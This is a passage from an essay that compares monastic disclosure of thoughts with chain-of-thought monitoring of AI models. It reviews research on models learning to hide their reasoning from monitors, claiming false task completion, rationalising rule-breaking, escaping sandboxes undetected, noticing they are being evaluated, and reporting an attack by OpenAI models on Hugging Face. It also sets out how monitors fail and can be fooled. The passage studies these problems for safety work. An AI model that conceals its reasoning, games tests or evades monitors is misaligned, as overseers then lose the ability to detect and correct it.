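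The separation is also incomplete. Although the scores are separate, the model that cheats and the model that confesses share the same weights, the internal settings that training adjusts. Training the model to confess might therefore make its answers more honest too, or might make them worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the adapter can't affect that work. This is closer to the Church's arrangement, in which the rector normally does not hear the confessions of his own students. But sharing weights may have a benefit. Barak and colleagues hope that a model confessing to its own work can draw on internal activity that never reached the written reasoning, though they have not tested how much this helps.

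The third difference is that a developer wants confessions so that it can act on them. It may repair a task, change the training data, or decide not to release the model. These actions don't lower the score of the answer the model confessed to, but they do shape later models. The Jesuits similarly distinguished between posting a man and punishing him, and models might likewise learn that disclosure has drawbacks. Haskins and colleagues' customer-service model learned to hide its reasoning just from reading about a monitor, and future models will probably train on text that explains what developers do with confessions.

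### The case for training disclosure

Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that made their next action easier to predict. They argue that training changes a model's reasoning even if developers leave the reasoning alone. Training for correct answers shapes the reasoning to help the model reach those answers, and doesn't reward keeping details that only a monitor needs. Training a model to be brief, which saves money, removes more of those details. The researchers conclude that developers should train for monitorability deliberately, as they already train for good behaviour.

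The most obvious way to do this is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025 and got limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model too little information about how to change its reasoning. Their own method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts.

This approach can be reconciled with Baker and colleagues' result. A model can avoid a penalty for writing about cheating by writing less. But a model rewarded for informative reasoning loses reward if it leaves out its plan, because the reasoning no longer helps to predict its action. The result is therefore a good argument against penalties but a weak one against other kinds of training on reasoning.

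It is harder to tell whether such training would also teach the model to manage its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues wanted to avoid producing a model that usually writes readable reasoning but can hide a plan when it has a reason to. They point out that Google's Gemini 4 Argon already combines these two traits, because it generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. They say no training objective can guarantee that a model won't turn out this way. On science questions, their trained model showed no meaningful gain in its ability to control its reasoning after they adjusted for the length of what it wrote. That is reassuring, though the test is only a proxy for hiding a plan.

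On this evidence, the norm should be narrower than a ban on all training that involves a model's reasoning. Developers have good reason not to penalise a model for what its reasoning reveals, but much less reason to avoid rewarding it for disclosing more, provided they try this on a copy first and check the result with monitors and tests not used in the training.

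## Who is fit to hear everything?

A model learns concealment only after many rounds of training with a penalty, but an angry elder could silence a monk in one conversation, as well as other monks who heard about it later.

### An elder who had never been tempted

In Cassian's second *Conference*, Moses tells of a young monk who hoped for comfort and a cure when he admitted to an old man that lust was troubling him. The old man called him a miserable creature who did not deserve the name of monk. The young monk left in despair, stopped looking for a cure, and set off for a village to find a wife.

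On the way he met Apollos, whom Moses calls the most skilful of the elders. Apollos noticed that the young man looked gloomy and asked why. The young man could not answer, so Apollos pressed him until he explained. Apollos said he felt the same desires every day, and asked him to put off leaving for just one day.

Apollos went to the old man's cell and prayed for the young man's temptation to pass to the old man. Soon the old man was running about like a lunatic, and he hurried down the road the young man had taken. Apollos stopped him and said that the devil had never before thought him worth attacking. The old man had condemned a struggle he knew nothing about, and he could not hold out for even the one day Apollos had asked of the young man.

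The young monk had done what he was supposed to do by telling an elder the truth before acting on the thought. The elder's reply convinced him that nobody with his trouble could be a monk, so he had no reason to tell anyone else. Apollos found out only because he happened to meet the monk and could read his face.

One harsh reply could also silence people who were not there. The story of the Syrian elder made Germanus and Cassian less willing to disclose their thoughts, so even a perfectly kind elder in Egypt would have heard less from them without knowing why.

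Moses replies that the clumsiness of "one old man or of a few" should not put anyone off. But he has just said that most old men have grown old in laziness and owe their authority only to their age. If he is right about most of them, Germanus was sensible to be careful.

### What an elder needed

Moses wanted younger monks to ignore an elder's grey hair and ask how he had spent his youth and whether older monks had trained him. A beginner could use this test without judging the elder's wisdom himself, because other people could tell him about the elder's past.

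An elder also needed sympathy, which the old man lacked. Stewart tells of a monk who moved in with a woman and had a child with her. The other monks shunned them, but Poemen sent a gift of wine for the birth, and this kindness made the monk realize that he had abandoned his vocation. Without approving of what the monk did, Poemen had kept on good terms with someone who might otherwise never have spoken to a monk again.

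Elders were supposed to disclose their own thoughts too. In another story Stewart retells, an elder whose discipline had slipped was invited to advise some brothers, and realised afterwards that he was giving advice but getting none. To help a younger monk open up, elders often talked about their own failures, as Apollos did.

Finally, an elder had to keep secrets. Moses knows the harsh old man well but refuses to name him, because that would be like publishing the sins a brother had disclosed. But a young monk who heard the story would still not know which elder to avoid.

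Disciples also had to be discreet. Abba Isaias warned against telling one's thoughts to everyone within earshot. In Stewart's summary, a monk who did this lost the benefit of one elder's considered judgment, got little attention from the people he pestered, and could upset monks who were not strong enough to hear his thoughts.

### When the hearer exploits the disciple

A kind elder can also do harm, by keeping a disciple close and exploiting him or her. In 1964 Jean Vanier, a Canadian layman, founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Many people considered him a living saint and sought his spiritual guidance. In February 2020, nine months after he died, L'Arche published the findings of an inquiry it had commissioned. Six women without disabilities had given credible and consistent accounts of Vanier starting sexual relations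 with them between 1970 and 2005, usually while guiding them spiritually. He gave mystical explanations for what he did and told women to keep it secret. In 2023 a commission of scholars identified at least 25 women, in cases dating from 1952 to 2019.

Vanier would probably have met the desert elders' requirements. He was famous for his compassion, had decades of experience, and had been formed by an older man, the Dominican priest Thomas Philippe. But Rome had condemned Philippe in 1956 for sexually abusing women under his spiritual direction. The church's legal limits on religious superiors would not have covered Vanier, since he was not one.

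An elder's promise not to repeat what he hears protects the disciple, but the elder is the only one protected when a disciple promises not to repeat what the elder does. Ignatius compared the devil to a seducer who wants his words kept secret, and the comparison applies just as well to a director who asks for such a promise. The disciple's best protection is probably a second person to talk to freely, whom the director does not control. John of Gaza's rule against consulting a second elder would have removed that protection.

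### False alarms

AI monitors have to meet fewer requirements. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor must be capable enough, must not collude with the model it monitors, and must not be misled by rationalisations in the model's reasoning.

The harsh elder treated an ordinary temptation as proof of bad character. A monitor makes a similar mistake when it takes an honest failure for cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested how often this happens, using a small AI agent that had to match orders against delivery records. The agent saw a score it could raise without doing the work. In 60 runs, it tried a known way of cheating 14 times and failed honestly 35 times. Other models read a log of its actions and judged whether it had cheated.

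| Monitor | Instructions | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Look for two named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Look for anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Look for two named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Look for anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | – | 14 | 1 |

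Changing the small Llama monitor's instructions reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Gemini, which was much better at the task, rarely made a false accusation with either set of instructions. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few cheats. The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane knew in advance which two kinds of cheating to look for.

Kezendirane then tested the monitors on a kind of cheating that neither the rules nor the instructions named, in which the agent did extra work nobody had asked for to raise its percentage of completed orders. Gemini usually described this correctly, but it flagged none of the first five cases and none of 25 more. It lacked what the monks called discernment, as would an elder who heard only charity in the fundraising plan of Evagrius's monk. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 when it had the full log, but its explanations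 described things that had not happened. When Kezendirane gave it more evidence, it also flagged 15 of 25 honest runs that looked similar.

Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when a monitor reads millions of runs. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests. If one in ten of ten million runs were an honest failure, a monitor that flagged one in 35 of those failures would raise more than 28,000 false alarms. OpenAI's monitor must have a much higher threshold for raising an alert, which keeps the workload manageable, but the number of alerts doesn't measure how much it misses.

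Monitors do worse on some other tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that claimed to have finished a job when they had not. When a simple statistical detector flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, half of those were false alarms. The best AI judge found far fewer of the real cases for the same amount of human checking. Kezendirane notes that the judges relied on surface signs, such as a confident closing statement, and gave too little weight to what the agent had changed.

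### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

The agent in Kezendirane's experiment was also Llama 8B, so the Llama 8B monitor was judging a model as capable as itself, while Gemini was judging a weaker one. A smaller Llama monitor, weaker than the agent, caught at most two of the 14 cheats even with the fullest evidence.

That is discouraging, but a weak monitor can do better with help. Kezendirane cites work by Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that dividing up the monitoring suitably let weaker models monitor stronger agents. A weak monitor may also be enough for a model that reports its own faults, as in OpenAI's confession experiment, though developers most need monitors for models that don't.

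Strong monitors have limits too. Martin and Roger (2026), whom Kezendirane also cites, found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when they came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

### Judging its own work

Developers can avoid weak monitors by using their strongest models for monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. But then the monitor may be closely related to the model it monitors, or may be the same model.

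In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that the models often judged their own work too leniently. In one experiment, a model wrote a code change and then rated whether it was correct. It rated a working change above a broken one in about 99 of 100 random pairs when it did the rating in a new conversation, but in 89 when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply. In another, models that had written insecure code because of malicious instructions hidden in their files were five times as likely to approve it when they reviewed it as their own earlier work.

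The bias appeared mainly when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more time to think. Developers can therefore avoid most of the bias by having the review done in a new conversation. They could easily miss the problem, though, because the bias mostly disappears when they test a monitor on code that another model wrote.

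Elders were supposed to recognise themselves in the people they heard, and this made them gentler. Sympathy changed how Apollos spoke to the young monk but not his judgment, and he never told the monk that leaving was a good idea. The models' leniency, by contrast, changed their verdicts.

The evidence that models favour related models is weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always writes better answers than its rival would be right to prefer its own every time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested two monitors on accounts written by a Qwen model. The monitor running on the same Qwen model gained no more from the accounts than one running on a DeepSeek model. The Qwen monitor gained 11.2 per cent on one test and 51.5 on another, compared with 12.0 and 73.3 for the DeepSeek monitor. So a capable related model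 reading in a new conversation is probably a better monitor than a weak unrelated one, at least for models that are not deliberately protecting each other.

### Reasoning that sounds innocent

A monitor can also be too easy to persuade. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small Llama model in behaviors such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote justifications for doing so. In one case it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

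An untrained copy of the same model acted as monitor. In a growing number of cases, it correctly identified a violation when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. Howe and Carroll note that such reasoning could be perfectly faithful and still mislead a monitor, because the reasoning may really have led the model to its answer.

A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was fooled in at most two of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll worried that companies would keep using small monitors to save money, but this is less of a concern now that frontier models often do the monitoring. A developer who uses a small monitor could have it judge the action before and after seeing the reasoning, and investigate any case where its verdict changes.

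Monitoring sometimes fails for reasons that have little to do with the monitor. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models tasks containing an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for how it treats its workers. In one version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the other, the prompt only mentioned the detail in passing. Among the cases where the detail changed the model's behaviour, they counted how often a monitor detected its influence.

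The monitor caught 60 to 94 per cent of these cases when the model had instructions to hide the influence, because the instructions tended to appear in the model's reasoning. When the influence came from a passing remark instead, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four kinds of task. On everyday choices, telling the model to concentrate on practical factors cut detection further, from 16 to 5 per cent, but the remark kept its influence. A developer might well add that instruction to make a model fairer, but it would mostly make the model's bias harder to see.

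The monitor had already been told which detail to look for, so a more capable one would probably not have done much better. But detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent when the model had to work through several facts to see why the detail mattered. This supports Bürger and colleagues' view that monitoring works best when the behaviour takes many steps of reasoning. It also means that tests in which a model is instructed to keep a secret will overstate how well monitors find ordinary bias.

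### When a rebuke reaches a model

In both settings, an unreliable hearer makes the information unreliable, but a monk who is wrongly rebuked may also say less next time. A monitor's false alarms waste reviewers' time and may teach them to ignore the monitor, but they don't affect the model's later runs as long as they never reach the model.

A developer can pass a rebuke on to a model by adding it to the model's context, the text it is working from. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested the effect of mistaken rebukes by inserting signs of doubt into half-finished derivations that were correct so far. This disrupted 13.0 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's derivations, or 22.8 per cent when the prompt also asked for active rethinking. Alarms would improve this model's accuracy only if more than 56 to 59 per cent of them were right, so a detector that is wrong about half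 of the runs it flags would probably do more harm than good. At least one other model could benefit even if more than 70 per cent of the alarms were wrong. These figures measure accuracy and do not show that a rebuked model becomes less candid.

Training can make a model less candid even if nobody has rebuked it. This happened to Haskins and colleagues' customer-service model, which had only read about a monitor, just as Germanus had only heard about somebody else's elder.

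When a developer penalises an AI system each time a monitor raises an alarm, the monitor's errors matter even more. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when such penalties favour concealment. If the system cannot solve a task but can easily cheat and hide the cheating, the monitor would have to catch cheating almost every time to deter concealment. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor starts raising fewer alarms but the independent one does not, the system has probably learned to hide its cheating from the training monitor.

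Hochberg also finds two alternatives to using only a penalty, neither of which always favours concealment. A developer can remove the reward for cheating, or reward the system for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task. The second is close to what Apollos did. The young monk thought he had to master his desires or leave, and Apollos showed him that he could admit he had not mastered them and stay.

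## What about thoughts that are never put into words?

The young monk whom Apollos helped could say what was troubling him, but the men Climacus watched praying for people they lusted after could not have told anyone, because they had not noticed their own lust. The disciple with the seven crowns had forgotten his rejected thoughts by morning. To catch thoughts that went unnoticed or were forgotten, monks relied on daily self-examination, on watching how a person behaved, and on the belief that some elders could see into hearts. AI developers now need their own ways to monitor unwritten reasoning, because models released in 2026 can do far more than their predecessors without writing any reasoning.

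### Keeping count

Reviewing one's day is a practice older than monasticism. Seneca describes going over his day each night, once the lamp was out and his wife had fallen silent. Dorotheus of Gaza taught monks to examine every evening how they had spent the day, and every morning how they had spent the night.

Climacus thought that even a day was too long to remember accurately. At a monastery near Alexandria, he noticed that the monk in charge of the refectory wore a small notebook on his belt, in which he wrote down his thoughts each day to show the abbot. Climacus says a good banker works out his profit or loss every evening, but can't do it clearly unless he has made a note every hour.

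Ignatius's version of the notebook is closer to a measurement. In the *Spiritual Exercises*, a person picks one fault and resolves in the morning to avoid it. After the midday meal and again after supper, he reviews the hours and marks a dot on a line for each lapse. He then compares the day's two lines, each day with the day before, and each week with the last.

Keeping count this way is a good remedy for forgetting. The disciple with the seven crowns would have had seven dots to show his elder. But the person keeping count also chooses what to count, so the dots reveal little about a fault he doesn't suspect. A falling count may mean that he is improving or that he has stopped noticing.

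### What other people could see

Benedict's Rule puts a newcomer under a senior monk, who watches closely whether the newcomer is eager for prayer, obedience and humbling treatment. The senior can learn a lot this way even if the newcomer doesn't understand himself at all.

Some elders had a reputation for seeing much more. In the desert sayings, Paul the Simple, a disciple of Antony, watches monks going into church and sees the state of each soul as plainly as other people see faces. One man goes in dark, led by demons, and comes out bright. When Paul asks him to explain, the man says he had lived in sexual sin for a long time, and a reading from Isaiah during the service had made him resolve to stop. Even in this story, Paul saw that something had changed but had to ask what it was.

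The elder whose disciple died with undisclosed sins was also known as Paul the Simple. If both stories are about the same man, an elder famous for reading hearts missed the sins of his own disciple.

Pachomius, who founded the first monastic community, had a similar reputation. Kordochkin puts that community at three thousand monks. According to an early Greek *Life*, a group of bishops questioned Pachomius about his gift. He answered in part that any sensible person who spends a few days among people can tell what each of them is like. He credited God with the rest, but close attention to conduct may explain much of what people called reading hearts.

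### Why an elder who knew should still ask

Climacus took the gift of clairvoyance seriously, but he still wanted an elder who had it to urge the disciple to tell his fault, because telling it brings forgiveness and comfort.

Suppose an elder knows that a monk has been keeping back coins when he sells his baskets. If the elder announces this, the monk may admit to the coins and nothing else, and in future he may wait to find out what the elder knows before speaking. If the monk tells the elder first, the fact disclosed is the same, but the monk has chosen to give up the secret and has less reason to stop there.

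Asking also helps when the elder is wrong, though Climacus does not give this as his reason. A beginner who has learned to distrust his own judgement might accept a false accusation from an elder he believes can read hearts. If the elder asks an open question first, the beginner's answer can still correct the elder.

### What a model can do in its head

Researchers use the term *no-CoT capability* for what a model can do without writing a chain of thought. The argument that a model must write out its reasoning holds only for tasks beyond this capability. As the capability grows, less of the model's reasoning is guaranteed to appear where a monitor can read it.

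Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by giving a model mathematics problems, allowing it no written working, and finding how hard a problem it can still solve. They express the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes.

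The exact size of the jump is uncertain. AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was about 30 minutes, and *astra is hard to monitor* reports AISI's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But even half the December figure would be more than three times the earlier record. A bigger limitation is that competition problems are self-contained, whereas an agent attempting sabotage has to respond to what it finds along the way. Forty minutes of mathematics may therefore correspond to much less than 40 minutes of planning sabotage.

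### Why the range is growing

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how initial training on text, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote affect a model's monitorability. The researchers tracked two proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability, meaning how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and controllability, meaning how well it can shape its written reasoning when told to.

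No-CoT capability improved with some changes of architecture and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first training:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the next three tokens of a text. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2.

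This result is awkward because a model's initial training is meant to lower perplexity. A developer can keep its graders from ever seeing the reasoning and still end up with a model that needs less of it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) contains further evidence linking lower perplexity to less need for written reasoning. It also includes a request that all the leading developers publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Larger models often have both lower perplexity and more layers, so a correlation alone can't show which of the two reduces the need for written reasoning.

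Controllability has also risen sharply. In March, no model that OpenAI tested scored above 15.4 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

In one example, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. The two older models named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. Recalling a name doesn't take a chain of steps, so the example doesn't show that Astra could hide a complicated plan this way. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning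 that a task required. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

*astra is hard to monitor* objects that a notebook can be useful to a plotter even if the secret police read it. He can write down train times and the price of eggs, and leave out only the word "revolution". Similarly, a model might write out its innocent-looking calculations and do only the incriminating step without writing it down. That seems right, and it means that even when a task is too long for a model to do without writing, the writing may contain nothing suspicious.

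### Watching conduct instead

A developer who can't rely on a model's reasoning can still watch what it does, as Benedict's senior monk did. AISI tested this by having models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent of theirs, and a newer model that AISI identifies only as DERWENT did so in 32 per cent.

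These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Conduct is less informative when a person or a model knows who is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn of a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

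### The dispute over Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built it with *recurrent depth*. Such a model repeats some of its layers, perhaps several times, before it writes each token, whereas an ordinary model goes through its layers once. The extra passes are a kind of reasoning that produces no text. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on safety experts' worries about Astra, reports studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

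Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could learn what had happened. Tech Brew reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

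Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computational depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. He said that monitorability was declining, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* calls the figure reassuring, because a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once.

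A factor of two may matter more than it sounds, though. The same post cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without writing. By that estimate, doubling the depth would make the problems about six times as long:

log 2 ÷ log 1.3 ≈ 2.64 doublings, and 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2

That is close to AISI's jump from six to 40 minutes, but the match may be a coincidence. Pachocki was comparing against GPT-4, not the models AISI had tested before. Repeating the same layers also probably helps less than adding new ones, and the researchers are not very confident in their estimate.

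Greenblatt wanted to know whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops later, and nothing Pachocki said ruled this out. Academic work gives some reason to doubt that companies would increase it very far. One small model ran up to 64 loops, but the largest looped model that researchers have described, released in July 2026, uses two. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models would follow the same pattern.

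The system card then confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the cause. Astra's written reasoning was shorter and less informative, and the model seemed to have less tendency to reason in writing and less need to. When it did reason at length, most of the difference disappeared. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that saw only Astra's actions did somewhat better than they had with Sol.

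Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave the reasons he had promised. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without any reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that growing intelligence probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the drop was larger than earlier trends would predict and occurred mostly on tests where a model might have something to hide.

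The critics were right that Astra had become harder to monitor, but they haven't shown that recurrent depth was the main cause. Pachocki's assurance about architecture was also oversimplified, because OpenAI's own November study lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without text.

Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the European Union's code of practice, developers now report this to the EU's AI Office. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers must not make models more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. A reporting rule doesn't go that far, because regulators would learn that a model had become harder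 to monitor, but the developer could still release it.

### Translating activity into text

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anything the model works out without writing it down has to be somewhere in these numbers. Developers can record all of them, but it is hard to tell what they mean.

The simplest tool is a *probe*. Researchers collect activations from runs where a model lied and runs where it told the truth, and fit a formula that separates the two. A probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only what its makers chose to look for, much as Ignatius's dots recorded only the fault a person had chosen to track.

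Natural language autoencoders are more open-ended. One network turns activations into a written description, and a second network tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. But it could also include an invented remark that doesn't affect the rebuilding, and a reader couldn't easily spot it.

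A developer therefore shouldn't treat a translation as proof of what a model was thinking. Even if a translator rarely described a plan to cheat that didn't exist, it would still do so for many honest runs out of millions.

### Can a model report its own state?

A developer could also ask the model what is going on inside it. To find out whether the answer would mean anything, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran an experiment in 2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which he knew the right answer because he had put it there:

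1. He recorded a model's activations while it read a text in capital letters, and again while it read the same text in ordinary type. The difference between the two gave him a pattern for "capitals".
2. He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

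In successful runs, the model immediately said that it noticed something and described it as loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about capitals, so it could not have got the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. In 100 runs without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

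On the g-mean² score that Guan and colleagues use for monitors, this result scores 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, slightly worse than a coin flip's 0.25. The score doesn't show that the model was very probably right when it said it noticed a thought, while its saying that it noticed nothing was almost no evidence that no thought was there. Elders could have said much the same about a disciple's report of having nothing to tell.

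In another test, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have checked its earlier activity in some way, which the shoppers who chose stockings by position did not do. But its reason was still false, and it could not detect that someone had tampered with that activity.

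These were artificial interventions, and a model that can detect a foreign pattern might still fail to detect an ordinary influence on its answer. The 20 per cent figure is also for a 2025 model.

### Replacing disclosure or checking it

Suppose the model repairing the delivery-date function writes only about calendars and leap years, but a translator describes its internal activity as "the tests check only three dates". The model may be planning to cheat. It may instead have noticed this when it opened the test file and not used it, or the translator may have made the description up.

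A researcher can test this by suppressing the pattern and running the model again. If the model had been about to return the three dates and now writes a general repair, the pattern affected what it wrote. Before telling the model what the translator found, the researcher can also ask whether it noticed anything about the tests. If it mentions the three dates, its answer confirms the translation. If it denies noticing them, either the translator or the model is wrong, and the developer knows which run to investigate.

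Climacus's reason for asking has no obvious equivalent for a model, since nobody knows whether a model gains anything from telling. But an elder who might be wrong had good reason to ask before he accused, and a developer with an unreliable translator has the same reason. *Loss of oversight* treats internal activity and honesty training as separate sources of evidence about a model. For now they are more useful together, because a translator and a model's own report can go wrong in different ways. Pachocki likewise hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that have direct access to its activity.

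Comparing the report with the translation could fail in two ways. If the same model produces both, it may make the same mistakes in each. And if a developer penalises a model for what the translator finds, the model may learn to make its activity unreadable, as Baker and colleagues' model learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

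## How far does the comparison hold?

A developer who doubts an explanation of a model's behaviour can test it by changing one thing and running the model again. Nobody can do that with the monks of Scetis, so what we can learn from them depends on who wrote down their stories and why.

### What the stories can support

People who valued disclosure wrote, collected and copied nearly all the desert stories. They had more reason to keep stories of cures than of relapses, and a monk who hid a thought until he died usually left no story.

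Suppose 100 monks each had a passion they were ashamed of. Fifty told an elder and 50 kept quiet, and 20 in each group got over it, so disclosure made no difference. But if collectors wrote down only the ten most striking recoveries among the monks who told, a later reader would see only cases in which disclosure was followed by recovery.

A fair test of disclosure would compare a community that practised it with a similar one that didn't, but no such comparison survives. Comparing individual monks would be less reliable, because a monk who walks twelve miles to admit something has probably half decided to give it up.

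Stories that embarrass the people telling them are more credible, because someone promoting the disclosure of thoughts would be unlikely to invent them. Cassian, for example, admits that he and Germanus hid bad thoughts, and his elder Moses says that most old men have grown old in laziness.

Legal texts are better evidence that superiors abused disclosure than edifying stories are that it cured anyone. In 1890 Rome cancelled rules it had approved, which an authority rarely does without cause. But a law doesn't show how common an abuse was. The evidence is therefore fairly strong on how superiors misused disclosures, weaker on how disciples hid thoughts or disclosed them for show, and weakest on whether telling a thought cured anyone.

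### Sufi masters and a Hasidic note

Sufism, the mystical tradition of Islam, also puts a novice under a master, or shaykh. In his Sufi handbook, *Qushayri Risala*, the eleventh-century scholar al-Qushayri tells novices to keep their secrets from everyone except the master. A novice who has "concealed even one breath" from the master has betrayed him. If the novice disagrees with an order, he must say so at once and accept a penance, such as a journey. The master may not overlook the novice's failings.

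This gives a novice a reason to keep his disagreements to himself. In an anecdote from the same chapter, the master al-Shibli told a beginner who visited him on Fridays to stay away if anything but God entered his mind between visits. Nobody could manage that, so a beginner who took it literally would also have to hide his thoughts to keep visiting. Al-Qushayri tells the story as a lesson in commitment and does not mention this difficulty.

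He is shrewder about visions. He says the novice must describe them to his master to empty his heart of them, and the master must keep them secret and make them seem unimportant. If the master admired visions, the novice would probably report many more of them.

Al-Qushayri also makes an exception to full disclosure. Some novices have thoughts so ugly that they cannot say them aloud. He tells these novices to ignore the thoughts and pray, and promises that the thoughts will soon end. Ignatius became free of his scruples only when he stopped confessing his past. Al-Qushayri also warns novices not to think their masters infallible, but he forbids them to oppose a master even in their hearts.

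Al-Qushayri's handbook describes how masters and novices ought to behave, and he wrote it with critics in mind. Salamah-Qudsi (2013) quotes a later Sufi, Ibn al-Arabi, who thought al-Qushayri put his doctrine of God at the start to answer people's suspicions. Like the monks' stories, the handbook is poor evidence of how often novices behaved that way.

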